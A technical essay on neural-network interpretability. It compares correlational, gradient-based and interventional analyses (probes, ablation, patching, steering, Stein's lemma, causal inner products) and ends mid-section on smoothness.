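# When correlational and derivative-based analyses of neural networks agree

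## What do correlations, derivatives and interventions each measure?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, called its activation, that depends on the input. Training sets the weights that connect one layer to the next, and no programmer decides what each unit will respond to. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training.

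Researchers analyse neural networks in three broad ways. In correlational analysis, they record activations over many inputs and look for statistical patterns. In derivative analysis, they differentiate a later quantity, usually the output, with respect to the activations. In interventional analysis, they overwrite activations, rerun the rest of the network and see what changes. Researchers often use one kind of result in place of another. For example, they steer behaviour with a direction found by fitting a statistical model to recorded activations, or they use a gradient because the intervention itself would take too much compute. Whether these substitutions are safe depends on when the three analyses give the same answer.

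### The methods and their formulas

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a chain of functions, each layer computed from the one before, with no randomness left once the input and any intervention are fixed. To study one layer it is enough to cut the chain there:

$$h = g(x), \qquad y = f(h).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, $g$ is all the computation before that layer and $f$ is all the computation after it. (If $h$ is only one component of a larger model and other signals flow around it, $f$ takes those signals as inputs too, and the formulas below hold them at their values for $x$.)

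The basic object of correlational analysis is the activation covariance,

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^\top\big],$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the data. Its entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is large and positive when units $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together, and clustering methods group units by it. A probe is a small model that predicts some property $z$ from the activations. The usual linear probe has the form $\hat z = w^\top h + b$, with a logistic function on top if $z$ is a yes-or-no label. High accuracy means that $z$ is decodable from the layer. A cruder relative, the difference-in-means direction, is the mean activation on examples with a concept minus the mean on examples without it.

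Derivative analysis uses the gradient $\nabla f(h)$ if the output is a single number, and the Jacobian, the matrix with entries $\partial y_i/\partial h_j$, if the output is a vector. Both are computed at a single input, and averaging them over the data gives the average derivative.

An intervention adds some change $\delta$ to the activations and measures

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h).$$

The common interventions differ in their choice of $\delta$:

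| Intervention | Change to unit $i$ |
|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-h_i$ |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar h_i - h_i$ |
| Activation patching from another input $x'$ | $h_i(x') - h_i(x)$ |
| Steering along a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ | $\alpha v_i$, the same on every input |

Other interventions include optimal ablation, which replaces a component with a constant that the experimenter optimises (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024), and resample ablation, which patches in an activation from a randomly drawn input. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes replacing an activation from adding to it, a difference that the common formula does not show. Ablation and patching replace the activation, so the unit no longer carries information about $x$, whereas steering preserves the unit's own signal and adds to it.

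The link between derivatives and interventions is the first-order Taylor expansion,

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \nabla f(h)^\top \delta + R,$$

where the remainder $R$ vanishes if $f$ is linear. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops $R$. The attraction is cost: an exact answer needs a separate forward pass for every unit, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

### What each result depends on

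The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a probe for a label both depend on the data and on $g$, but not on $f$. Changing the dataset changes $\Sigma$ even when the network stays the same.

A gradient depends on $f$ only near one point, and the data matter only because they supply that point. A finite intervention depends on $f$ at two points, $h$ and $h+\delta$, so its result depends on the size and direction of the change. The second point may lie outside the data support, the region of activation space that real inputs reach.

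Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the two sides of the layer "upstream" and "downstream". One of their upstream measures is itself built from a Jacobian, that of the hidden units with respect to the input, $\partial h/\partial x$. So the line does not run between statistics and calculus; a derivative of $h$ and a derivative with respect to $h$ are about different halves of the network. (In their small feedforward networks, the upstream and downstream measures sorted the units into largely different clusters.)

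The correlation between a unit and the network's own output depends on $f$, since $y=f(h)$, but only through the values that $f$ takes on real data. It gives no information about how $y$ would change if one unit changed and the others stayed fixed.

### A network with three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a toy linear network with one input and three hidden units, and a small change to it makes all of this concrete. Let the input $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and let

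$$h = (x,\; x,\; 2), \qquad y = h_1 + 0\cdot h_2 + 5h_3 = x + 10.$$

Unit 1 drives the output. Unit 2 copies unit 1, but its outgoing weight is zero. Unit 3 has a large outgoing weight but never varies. The ablation columns give the average size of the change in $y$.

| Unit | Correlation with $y$ | Gradient | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
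| 3 | undefined (covariance 0) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 have the same activation on every input, so no recording of their activations can distinguish them. A regression of $y$ on the activations can put all its weight on either one, and a regression that penalises large weights will give each half the weight. Makelov and colleagues call a unit like unit 2 causally disconnected, because setting it to any value does not change the output. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a network receives three integers and one hidden unit holds exactly the sum of the first two. A probe can recover that sum perfectly from the unit, but the unit has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is zero.

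Unit 3 is what Makelov and colleagues call dormant, meaning that patching in values from real data changes nothing, but patching in other values would. It has the largest gradient in the network. Zero-ablation moves the output by 10 and mean-ablation does not move it at all, so two standard ways of removing the same unit put it at the top and at the bottom of the list. Mean-ablation measures how much the unit's variation contributes, which is nothing, while zero-ablation measures what happens at an activation of 0, a value that unit 3 never takes.

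Even the 10 needs careful interpretation. The output falls by the same amount on every input, so the two inputs still give outputs 2 apart. The shift would make the next step fail if that step compared $y$ with a fixed threshold of 10, but it would have no effect if the step only compared outputs with each other.

Curvature cannot explain the disagreements in the table, because the network is linear. Multiplying the gradient by the change in a unit's activation gives every ablation effect exactly. For unit 3, this is $5\times(-2)=-10$ for zero-ablation and $5\times 0=0$ for mean-ablation. The gradient alone does not include how much each ablation changes the activation.

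Trained models also have units like unit 3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for each of various grammatical phenomena in several language models, once with zeros and once with a mean activation, and compared the losses in accuracy. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in the first five models are around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, so the two ablations are nearly the same operation, whereas GPT-2's means often differ from zero.

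### A label is not an output

Some apparent disagreements between probes and gradients arise because the two usually have different targets. In the framework of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, and the probe maps the model's activations to a property $z$ with its own labels. Belinkov's example is a sentiment classifier and a probe that predicts parts of speech. The probe's weights and the gradient of the sentiment score may well point in unrelated directions without either result being wrong.

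A successful probe also does not show that the network uses $z$. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy with training sets in which every example had the same value of $z$. Probes could still learn to predict $z$, even though it could not help with the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses for interventions to test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on do not drive the behaviour it predicts.

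To compare the two methods fairly, we need to give them the same target. We can regress the model's output on the activations and compare the result with the gradient of that output. Or we can differentiate an output that expresses the label. For a probe that detects whether a sentence's subject is plural, that output would be the model's preference for a plural verb over a singular one. Matching the targets removes only part of the problem, since the correlation column in the table already uses $y$ as its target and unit 2 still has a correlation of 1.

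### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto three rungs, which *Caliper* (2026) writes compactly as follows:

- Association, $P(Y \mid X=x)$: what to expect of $Y$ on seeing that $X$ is $x$.
- Intervention, $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$: what to expect of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$.
- Counterfactual, $P(Y_{X=x} \mid X=x', Y=y')$: what $Y$ would have been under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ in fact occurred.

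*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. An associational question is whether activations predict refusal. An interventional question is whether overwriting a layer changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

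Probes and covariances clearly belong on the rung of association, and ablation, patching and steering on the rung of intervention. Gradients are harder to place. Joshi and colleagues class gradient attribution as associational because it measures local sensitivity without manipulating anything. Geiger and colleagues had earlier interpreted gradients causally, because a partial derivative is the limit of $[f(h+\epsilon e_i)-f(h)]/\epsilon$ as $\epsilon \to 0$, where $e_i$ picks out unit $i$, and the numerator is the causal effect of raising that unit by $\epsilon$. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) likewise notes that gradients sometimes approximate an average causal effect.

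The three-unit network supports the causal reading of gradients. Units 1 and 2 have identical recordings, so every associational quantity is the same for both, but their gradients are 1 and 0. A gradient therefore belongs on the rung of intervention, for vanishingly small changes. Joshi and colleagues' worry about how people use gradients is still fair, since sensitivity on one prompt does not establish importance over many.

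They also hold that patching alone does not reach the counterfactual rung, because a counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for raw activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) observes that a neural network's causal model, unlike that of most systems studied causally, is known with certainty down to the individual parameters. Given the input, nothing in Asiaee's chain is uncertain. We can find what the network would have produced on the same input with unit 1 at another value by setting unit 1 to that value and running $f$. The objection does apply when the variable is a concept such as honesty, for which nobody has the equations, or when someone infers "this component is the mechanism" from "changing this component changed the output".

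Such overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 scored claims could be read as stronger causal claims than the method supports. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately, and the figure fell to 47% under a more lenient coding. In a separate paper, *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined 30 interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. For patching, they list the assumption that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, which is exactly the situation with unit 3.

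### What "agree" can mean

Two analyses can agree in a weak sense by ranking the units in the same order of importance. This is often all a researcher needs to choose which units to study next, but the scores themselves can still differ a lot. For example, the vectors $(3,2,1)$ and $(3,-2,-1)$ rank three units identically by absolute size, but their cosine similarity is only 0.29.

Agreement on directions is a stronger requirement, and it is the relevant one for steering, which depends on a combination of units. In the three-unit network, the covariances of the units with the output form the vector $(1,1,0)$ and the gradient is $(1,0,5)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.14. Methods can also agree on a subspace without agreeing on any single direction inside it. Joshi and colleagues warn against interpreting individual axes when the evidence identifies only the subspace.

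Agreement on magnitudes requires the numbers themselves to match, as when attribution patching predicts a change of $-10$ and patching the network produces that change. But some magnitudes depend on how each unit is scaled. Multiplying unit 1's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, while raising the unit's variance a hundredfold and cutting its gradient tenfold. This pushes the unit up a ranking by variance and down a ranking by gradient. The rescaling does not change the unit's correlation with the output, or its gradient multiplied by its standard deviation. Lange and colleagues were unsure whether to compare raw or normalised magnitudes, and computed both.

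## When does a regression slope equal an average derivative?

In the three-unit network, correlations and gradients disagreed even though the network was linear and both had the same target. But correlating one unit at a time is a fairly crude kind of statistics. A regression on all the units at once can separate their contributions, and its coefficients are much more closely related to the gradient. With unlimited data, least squares with an intercept gives

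$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,y),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)$ is the vector of covariances between each unit and the output. In some cases $\beta$ is exactly the average derivative $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)]$.

### Linear networks

If $f(h)=a^\top h+b$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)=\Sigma a$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the regression slope $\beta=a$, which is also the gradient at every input. This holds for any distribution of activations whose covariance $\Sigma$ is finite and invertible.

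The first condition is that $\Sigma$ is invertible. In the three-unit network it isn't, so regression there could not determine how to divide the weight between units 1 and 2. The second condition is that the regression includes every activation that $f$ depends on.

### Gaussian activations

If the activations are jointly Gaussian, the regression slope equals the average derivative even when $f$ is nonlinear. This is Stein's lemma, which follows from one integration by parts.

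Take a single unit with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and Gaussian density $p$. Differentiating the density gives $p'(h)=-(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$, so we can replace $(h-\mu)\,p(h)$ by $-\sigma^2p'(h)$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,f(h))=\int (h-\mu)f(h)p(h)\,dh=-\sigma^2\!\int f(h)p'(h)\,dh=\sigma^2\!\int f'(h)p(h)\,dh=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(h)].$$

The third equality is the integration by parts. The boundary term $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes at infinity unless $f$ grows extraordinarily fast. For many units, the density satisfies $\nabla p(h)=-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar h)\,p(h)$, and the same steps give

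$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,f(h))=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)].$$

The equality does not require $f$ to be close to linear. If $h$ is a standard normal variable and $f(h)=h^3$, the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]=3$ and the average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2]=3$. If $f(h)=h^2$, both are zero, although $h$ completely determines the output. So the two analyses can give the same number even when the derivative at almost every input differs from it.

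The lemma requires that $f$ have no jumps and that its derivative have a finite average. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, has a kink but no jump, so ReLU networks qualify. The lemma fails for a hard threshold, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, but whose covariance with a standard normal input is about 0.40 if the threshold is at zero. The lemma can therefore apply when the target is a model's score for an answer, which varies continuously, but not when the target is whether the model gets the answer right, which jumps from 0 to 1.

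*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) used the lemma to connect two popular ways of explaining a single prediction. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, runs the model on the same kind of noisy inputs and fits a linear regression to the outputs. The two methods have the same expected result for any invertible noise covariance. In small networks with at most 15 input features, the explanations had nearly converged after about 100 noisy copies. The number of copies each method needs may differ more in high dimensions, since the number in the paper's guarantees grows with $\ln d$ for averaged gradients and with at least $d\ln d$ for the regression, where $d$ is the number of features.

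These experimenters could rely on the lemma because they drew the noise from a Gaussian themselves. Recorded activations have whatever distribution the data and the earlier layers produce. The output of a ReLU, for example, cannot be Gaussian because it is never negative.

### One unit with any distribution

For a single unit we can drop the Gaussian assumption and see exactly what changes. Let

$$W(t)=\int_t^\infty (u-\mu)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'(t)=-(t-\mu)\,p(t).$$

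Integrating by parts again, $\mathrm{Cov}(h,f(h))=\int f'(t)W(t)\,dt$. Dividing by the variance gives

$$\beta=\int f'(t)\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad w(t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h-\mu\mid h>t]\;P(h>t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, credits this result to a 1996 paper by the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki. The weights are never negative and they integrate to 1, so the slope is a genuine weighted average of derivatives. But the weights peak at the mean and fall to zero at the ends of the range, whatever the shape of the data. They equal the density $p$ when $h$ is Gaussian, which gives back Stein's lemma. For other distributions the slope and the average derivative can be far apart, as they are here for $f(h)=h^3$:

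| Distribution of $h$ | Weight $w(t)$ | Regression slope | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | the density itself | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | $\tfrac34(1-t^2)$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | $t\,e^{-t}$ | 18 | 6 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | $\tfrac12$ between −1 and 1 | 1 | 3 |

The exponential row roughly describes a unit that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Most of the data lie near zero, where the regression weight is smallest, so the slope mostly reflects the derivative at larger activations.

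In the last row, the unit takes only the values $-1$ and $1$. The slope is the rise in $f$ between them divided by 2, so it depends on derivatives at values the unit never takes, while the average derivative depends only on the derivatives at the two endpoints. With a saturating function such as $f(h)=\tanh(5h)$, which is almost flat at both endpoints, the slope is about 1 and the average derivative is about 0.0009. I would not call either wrong, since the slope measures how $f$ differs between the unit's two real states and the derivative measures how $f$ responds to a small nudge to one of them.

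With several non-Gaussian units, including all of them in the regression no longer guarantees that each coefficient is a weighted average of derivatives. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient on one unit is still a weighted average of derivatives with respect to that unit if the unit's expected value, given the others, is a linear function of them. This holds for elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian. Ishimaru (2021), in *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects*, separates two layers of averaging, one over values of the unit and one over settings of the other variables. Settings in which the unit varies more get more weight.

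If that expected value is curved, the weights shrink and a bias term appears. In one of Kunievsky's simulations, a variable $T$ equals $\sin X$ plus noise, while the outcome equals $\sin^2X+X^2$ plus separate noise and doesn't depend on $T$. Regressing the outcome on both $T$ and $X$ still gives $T$ a coefficient of $-0.512$, because a straight line in $X$ misses the outcome's curvature and $T$ is correlated with what the line misses. Adding an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[T\mid X]$ to the regression removes the bias, but estimating it for thousands of units would itself be a serious modelling problem.

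### Leaving out an activation

More often, the slope differs from the average derivative because the regression omits a correlated unit. Suppose $y=h_1$, and a second unit $h_2$ has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.9 with $h_1$. Both units have variance 1. Regressing $y$ on $h_2$ alone gives a slope of 0.9, while the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is 0. More data will not remove this difference, because $y$ really is 0.9 higher on average on inputs where $h_2$ is one unit higher. Regressing on both units gives the coefficients $(1,0)$, which match the derivatives.

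For Gaussian activations, Stein's lemma gives the general formula. Split the units into a recorded set $S$ and an omitted set $R$. Regressing on the recorded ones gives

$$\beta_S=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_S f]+\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_R f],$$

where $\Sigma_{SR}$ holds the covariances between the two sets. The second term is the effect of the omitted units, passed on through their correlation with the recorded ones. It disappears if the omitted units are uncorrelated with the recorded ones, or if their average gradient is zero.

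A regression on the activations of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can easily omit some of the inputs to $f$. A transformer splits text into tokens and maintains a vector of activations, the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer's components take these vectors as input and add their outputs to them, and the attention components also move information between positions. Suppose a researcher regresses the model's next-token score on the residual stream at the last position after layer 10. Attention in later layers also uses the layer-10 vectors at earlier positions, so the regression omits most of the inputs to $f$. Using only one attention head's output omits even more, because the residual stream carries all the other information past that head.

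"Every activation" therefore means the whole residual stream after the layer, at every position that can still influence the output. With 4,096 units per position and 100 positions, there are 409,600 regressors, and the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse until there are more examples than regressors. A gradient avoids this problem because differentiation automatically holds the other activations fixed. The problem also goes away after the last layer, where the prediction at a position depends only on the vector at that position.

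### Patterns and filters

Many analyses never divide by $\Sigma$. They use the raw covariance between each unit and the output, and even in a linear network this differs from the gradient:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)=\Sigma\,\nabla f.$$

Take the two units above, with

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\,\nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

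The cosine similarity between the gradient and the covariance vector is $1/\sqrt{1.81}\approx0.74$. Nothing is missing from the data here, and nothing is nonlinear.

The two vectors are parallel only if the gradient is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning a vector that $\Sigma$ stretches without turning. In this example, the eigenvectors lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the angle between the two vectors is always less than 90°, because $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$ is always positive. But they can still be nearly perpendicular. If the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine of the angle can be as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa+1)$, which is 0.44 for the matrix above and 0.02 for $\kappa=10{,}000$.

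Whitening makes the covariance vector parallel to the gradient, whatever the gradient is. It replaces the activations with $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\bar h)$, whose covariance is the identity matrix. In the new coordinates, the gradient and the covariance vector are both $\Sigma^{1/2}\nabla f$, here about $(0.85,0.53)$. But each new coordinate mixes the old units, so the second entry no longer describes unit 2 alone.

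Neuroscientists met the same factor of $\Sigma$ when they decoded brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights $w$ that extract a signal $\hat s=w^\top x$ from the recording channels $x$, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal, the pattern that goes with a filter is

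$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

The filter is the gradient of the decoder's output with respect to the channels, and the pattern is the covariance vector up to scale. The filter and pattern are proportional for every filter only when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

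Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 contains a signal plus a distractor such as a heartbeat, $x_1=s+d$, and channel 2 contains only the distractor, $x_2=d$. The best filter is $(1,-1)$, since $x_1-x_2=s$. It gives the two channels equally large weights, although channel 2 contains none of the signal, because a filter's weights serve both to pick up the signal and to cancel noise. Brain researchers still convert filters to patterns for this reason, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

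Haufe and colleagues conclude that patterns are interpretable and filters generally are not. This is good advice for a decoder fitted to brain data, because the brain may not use the decoder's weights, but it doesn't carry over to the gradient of a neural network. If the later layers compute $h_1-h_2$, then unit 2 has a real effect, because replacing it with its average lets the distractor into the output. The gradient describes what the rest of the network does with each unit, while the pattern describes where the signal is.

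A difference-in-means direction differs from a probe for the same reason. Let $z$ be a label that is 1 on a share $q$ of the examples and 0 on the rest, and let $\delta$ be the mean activation of the first group minus that of the second. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)=q(1-q)\,\delta$, so $\delta$ is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label. Regressing the label on the activations gives a probe proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, replaces $\Sigma$ with the covariance within each class but gives the same direction.

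A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. Two classes have means $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$ and share the within-class covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference in means is $(3,0)$, entirely on channel 1. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, with twice as much weight on the channel whose mean is the same in both classes. The extra channel earns its place, since the classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92 and channel 1 alone at 0.83. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.45. (Researchers have measured such gaps in language models too, and compared how well each direction steers.)

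### Comparing a gradient with a steering vector

A gradient and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they are different kinds of object. A steering vector $v$ is a displacement, whereas a gradient or a set of probe weights $w$ is a rule for turning activations into a single number. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the difference precise by changing coordinates. If we describe the activations by $h'=Ah$, for an invertible matrix $A$, and adjust the rest of the network to compensate, then

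$$v'=Av,\qquad w'=A^{-\top}w,\qquad w'^\top v'=w^\top v.$$

Rescaling changes the cosine between $w$ and $v$ but not the product $w^\top v$, which is the first-order effect of the steering vector on the output. Suppose both vectors are $(1,1)$, so the cosine is 1 and the predicted effect is 2. If we rescale unit 1 as before, making its activation 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller, the gradient becomes $(0.1,1)$ and the steering vector becomes $(10,1)$. The predicted effect is still 2, but the cosine falls to 0.20.

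Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only conversion between displacements and reading rules that is consistent under all invertible changes of coordinates sends everything to zero. To get a nonzero conversion, we must choose an inner product $\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top Mv$, where $M$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix that fixes lengths and angles. This inner product pairs the displacement $v$ with the reading rule $Mv$. The usual cosine uses $M=I$. Choosing $M=\Sigma^{-1}$ pairs the difference in means $\delta$ with the discriminant probe $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and Haufe's patterns with his filters.

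Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network comes with particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about it, but they point out that these facts may belong to one training run and not to the function the network computes. For example, ordinary attention multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors, so applying any invertible $\Lambda$ to the queries and $\Lambda^{-\top}$ to the keys changes no output, but it can change the cosines between keys. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there. A general claim about residual-stream angles would still need them to be stable across training runs.

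### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing the inner product by what concepts mean. They work at the very end of a language model, where the final vector $\lambda(x)$ for a context $x$ meets an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big).$$

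The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are $\lambda^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, so the difference between the two output vectors is the gradient of those log-odds. If the differences for all male–female word pairs are parallel, their common direction $\bar\gamma_W$ is the gradient direction for the concept $W$.

A good steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ should raise this concept and leave alone every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. In symbols, steering requires

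$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W>0,\qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z=0.$$

Training alone does not fix an inner product, because transforming all the output vectors by $A$ and all the context vectors by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. So Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one in which separable concepts are orthogonal, $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\bar\gamma_Z=0$. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ then meets both steering conditions. The second holds by definition, and the first holds because $M$ is positive definite. Such an $M$ converts a gradient into a steering vector. (Here the gradient is the thing that $M$ multiplies, the reverse of the convention above, because Park and colleagues put the inner product on the output vectors.)

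To find $M$ without listing thousands of concepts, they make several assumptions:

- A causal inner product exists, and there are enough mutually separable concepts for their directions to span the whole space.
- For a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts, $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$, are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French says little about whether it is masculine or feminine in meaning.
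- A set of $d$ positive scale factors, which the first two assumptions leave undetermined, all equal 1.

Together these give $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, where the covariance runs over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for the last choice. The result whitens the output vectors, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it this way to study how languages interact inside a model. $M$ has the same form as the inverse activation covariance that relates patterns to filters, but its covariance is taken over words rather than recorded activations.

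They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, with larger values among related concepts such as verb forms. The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found that the orthogonality reported in this line of work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

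The steering results are more useful. For the context "Long live the", adding a growing multiple of $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ for the male-to-female concept made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. This steering also left the choice between "king" and "King" almost unchanged. At this layer, though, log-odds are linear in $\lambda$, so steering changes them by exactly the step size times an inner product. The test therefore checks the same near-zero inner products for specific words. It doesn't show what would happen at intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues do not address.

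Even at the last layer, one fixed inner product may not be enough. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding probe weights to a representation $\lambda$ a "type mismatch" and argue that no flat geometry captures how the model uses its vectors. They instead map $\lambda$ to the average output vector under the model's own predictions, $\phi(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma\mid\lambda]$, and add the probe weights there. The derivative of $\phi$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)$, so a small step along a probe $w$ changes $\lambda$ in the direction $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)^{-1}w$. The conversion is again an inverse covariance, but it now weights words by their predicted probability, so it changes with the context. If an exact linear probe exists, this path reaches a chosen probe value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted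 distribution from the original.

### Noise that the experimenter adds

The trouble with omitted activations comes from variation that the data supply. An experimenter can supply the variation instead. Add random noise $\xi$ to the activations, with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_\xi$, and record the change in output $\Delta y=f(h+\xi)-f(h)$. For small noise $\Delta y\approx J\xi$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h$. Multiplying by $\xi$ and averaging over the noise gives

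$$\mathbb{E}[\xi\,\Delta y^\top]\approx\mathbb{E}[\xi\xi^\top]\,J^\top=\Sigma_\xi J^\top.$$

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) uses this identity to study how a brain might learn without computing gradients directly. The correlation on the left-hand side has a causal meaning because the noise, like the treatment in a randomised trial, is independent of the input and of every activation the experimenter does not perturb. In the example with $y=h_1$, adding noise to $h_2$ alone never changes $y$, so the correlation is 0 rather than 0.9, even if nobody has recorded $h_1$.

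The factor of $\Sigma_\xi$ remains under randomisation. If the injected noise has the same 0.9 correlation between units as the data, the result is again proportional to $(1,0.9)$. But the experimenter now knows the covariance and can divide it out, or can avoid the problem by giving every unit independent noise of equal variance. With Gaussian noise, the identity is exact for noise of any size, by Stein's lemma, provided we replace $J$ by its average over the noisy activations. If the noise is large, this average may include activations that no real input produces.

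The main drawback is the number of runs. For one output and independent noise of equal variance in $n$ units, Kang and colleagues estimate that the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $k/(k+n+1)$ after $k$ perturbations. With 4,096 units, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 38,000 perturbations, whereas backpropagation gives the exact gradient in one backward pass. To need fewer runs, Kang and colleagues inject noise only in directions along which the activations already vary. $\Sigma_\xi$ then has no inverse, and the estimate omits the part of the gradient outside those directions.

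## Is it enough that the network is smooth?

A regression slope exactly equals the average derivative if the network is linear or the activations are Gaussian. Real layers satisfy neither condition, but approximate equality may be enough. Derivatives and regressions should roughly match for any distribution if $f$ changes slowly in a particular sense, because its slope at one activation then predicts its response to the variation found in data. However, this requires a strict condition that trained transformers often break.

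### Two meanings of smooth

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change:

$$|f(h')-f(h)|\le L\,\|h'-h\|.$$

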